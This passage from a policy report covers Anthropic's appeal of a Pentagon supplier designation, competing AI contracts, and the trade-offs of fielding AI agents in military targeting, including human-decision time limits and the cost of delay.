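Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Michael said the same day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. While the ruling stands, contractors whose products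 rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts.

Seventeen former national security officials have backed Anthropic's request. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. If they are right, suppliers may also become less willing to admit to buyers where their models are unreliable.

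By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other suppliers, including xAI and Google, on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Amodei wrote in February that the Department would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". When OpenAI made its deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included human responsibility for the use of force. That condition is looser than Anthropic's, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets. Under terms like these, the buyer has to set most of the limits on an agent's role.

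### The cost of delay

Pentagon officials argue that waiting for better evidence is itself dangerous. According to Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael has stressed that the Department has historically used too little AI. He says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The Air Force office that buys battle-management systems calls its approach "deliver to depreciate", which means fielding tools quickly, even imperfect ones, to close gaps in operations, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF PEO C3BM unveils new strategic framework to counter emerging threats*.

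Americans for Responsible Innovation wants tighter rules but sets out the military case fairly. AI can sort more sensor data than any staff, shorten the time between observation and decision, and keep a system working when an enemy cuts its link to its human controllers. The group considers this last ability the strongest argument for autonomy, but says that losing the link also prevents the controllers from stopping a mistake.

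The group proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defensive systems. This minimum would prevent some purely automatic approvals. It would not have saved the British Tornado shot down in 2003, because the crew that fired on it had about a minute to decide but lacked the information to use that time well.

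Delay in fielding agents can also lead to civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they don't act from fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. His argument concerns future weapons. The humanitarian case for today's agents is more modest. They could do checks that overworked staff leave undone, such as comparing a target record with newer data.

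Nobody has compared how many hazardous decisions the cell's staff make with and without the agent, so it is unclear whether delaying its introduction would lead to more deaths. Suppose the staff alone make two hazardous decisions in a month's 15,000 tracks and would make one with the agent's help. Each month of delay then results in one extra hazardous decision. If they would instead make three with the agent, each month of delay prevents one. The cell can start to find out at little risk by running the agent alongside the staff, without letting it influence their work, as soon as its access is secure.

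A unit under drone attack with no working defence may not be able to wait 30 days before using an agent. Its commander could reasonably go straight to supervised use of a tested agent in one narrow role, if the approval expires in weeks and a named official has accepted the extra risk.
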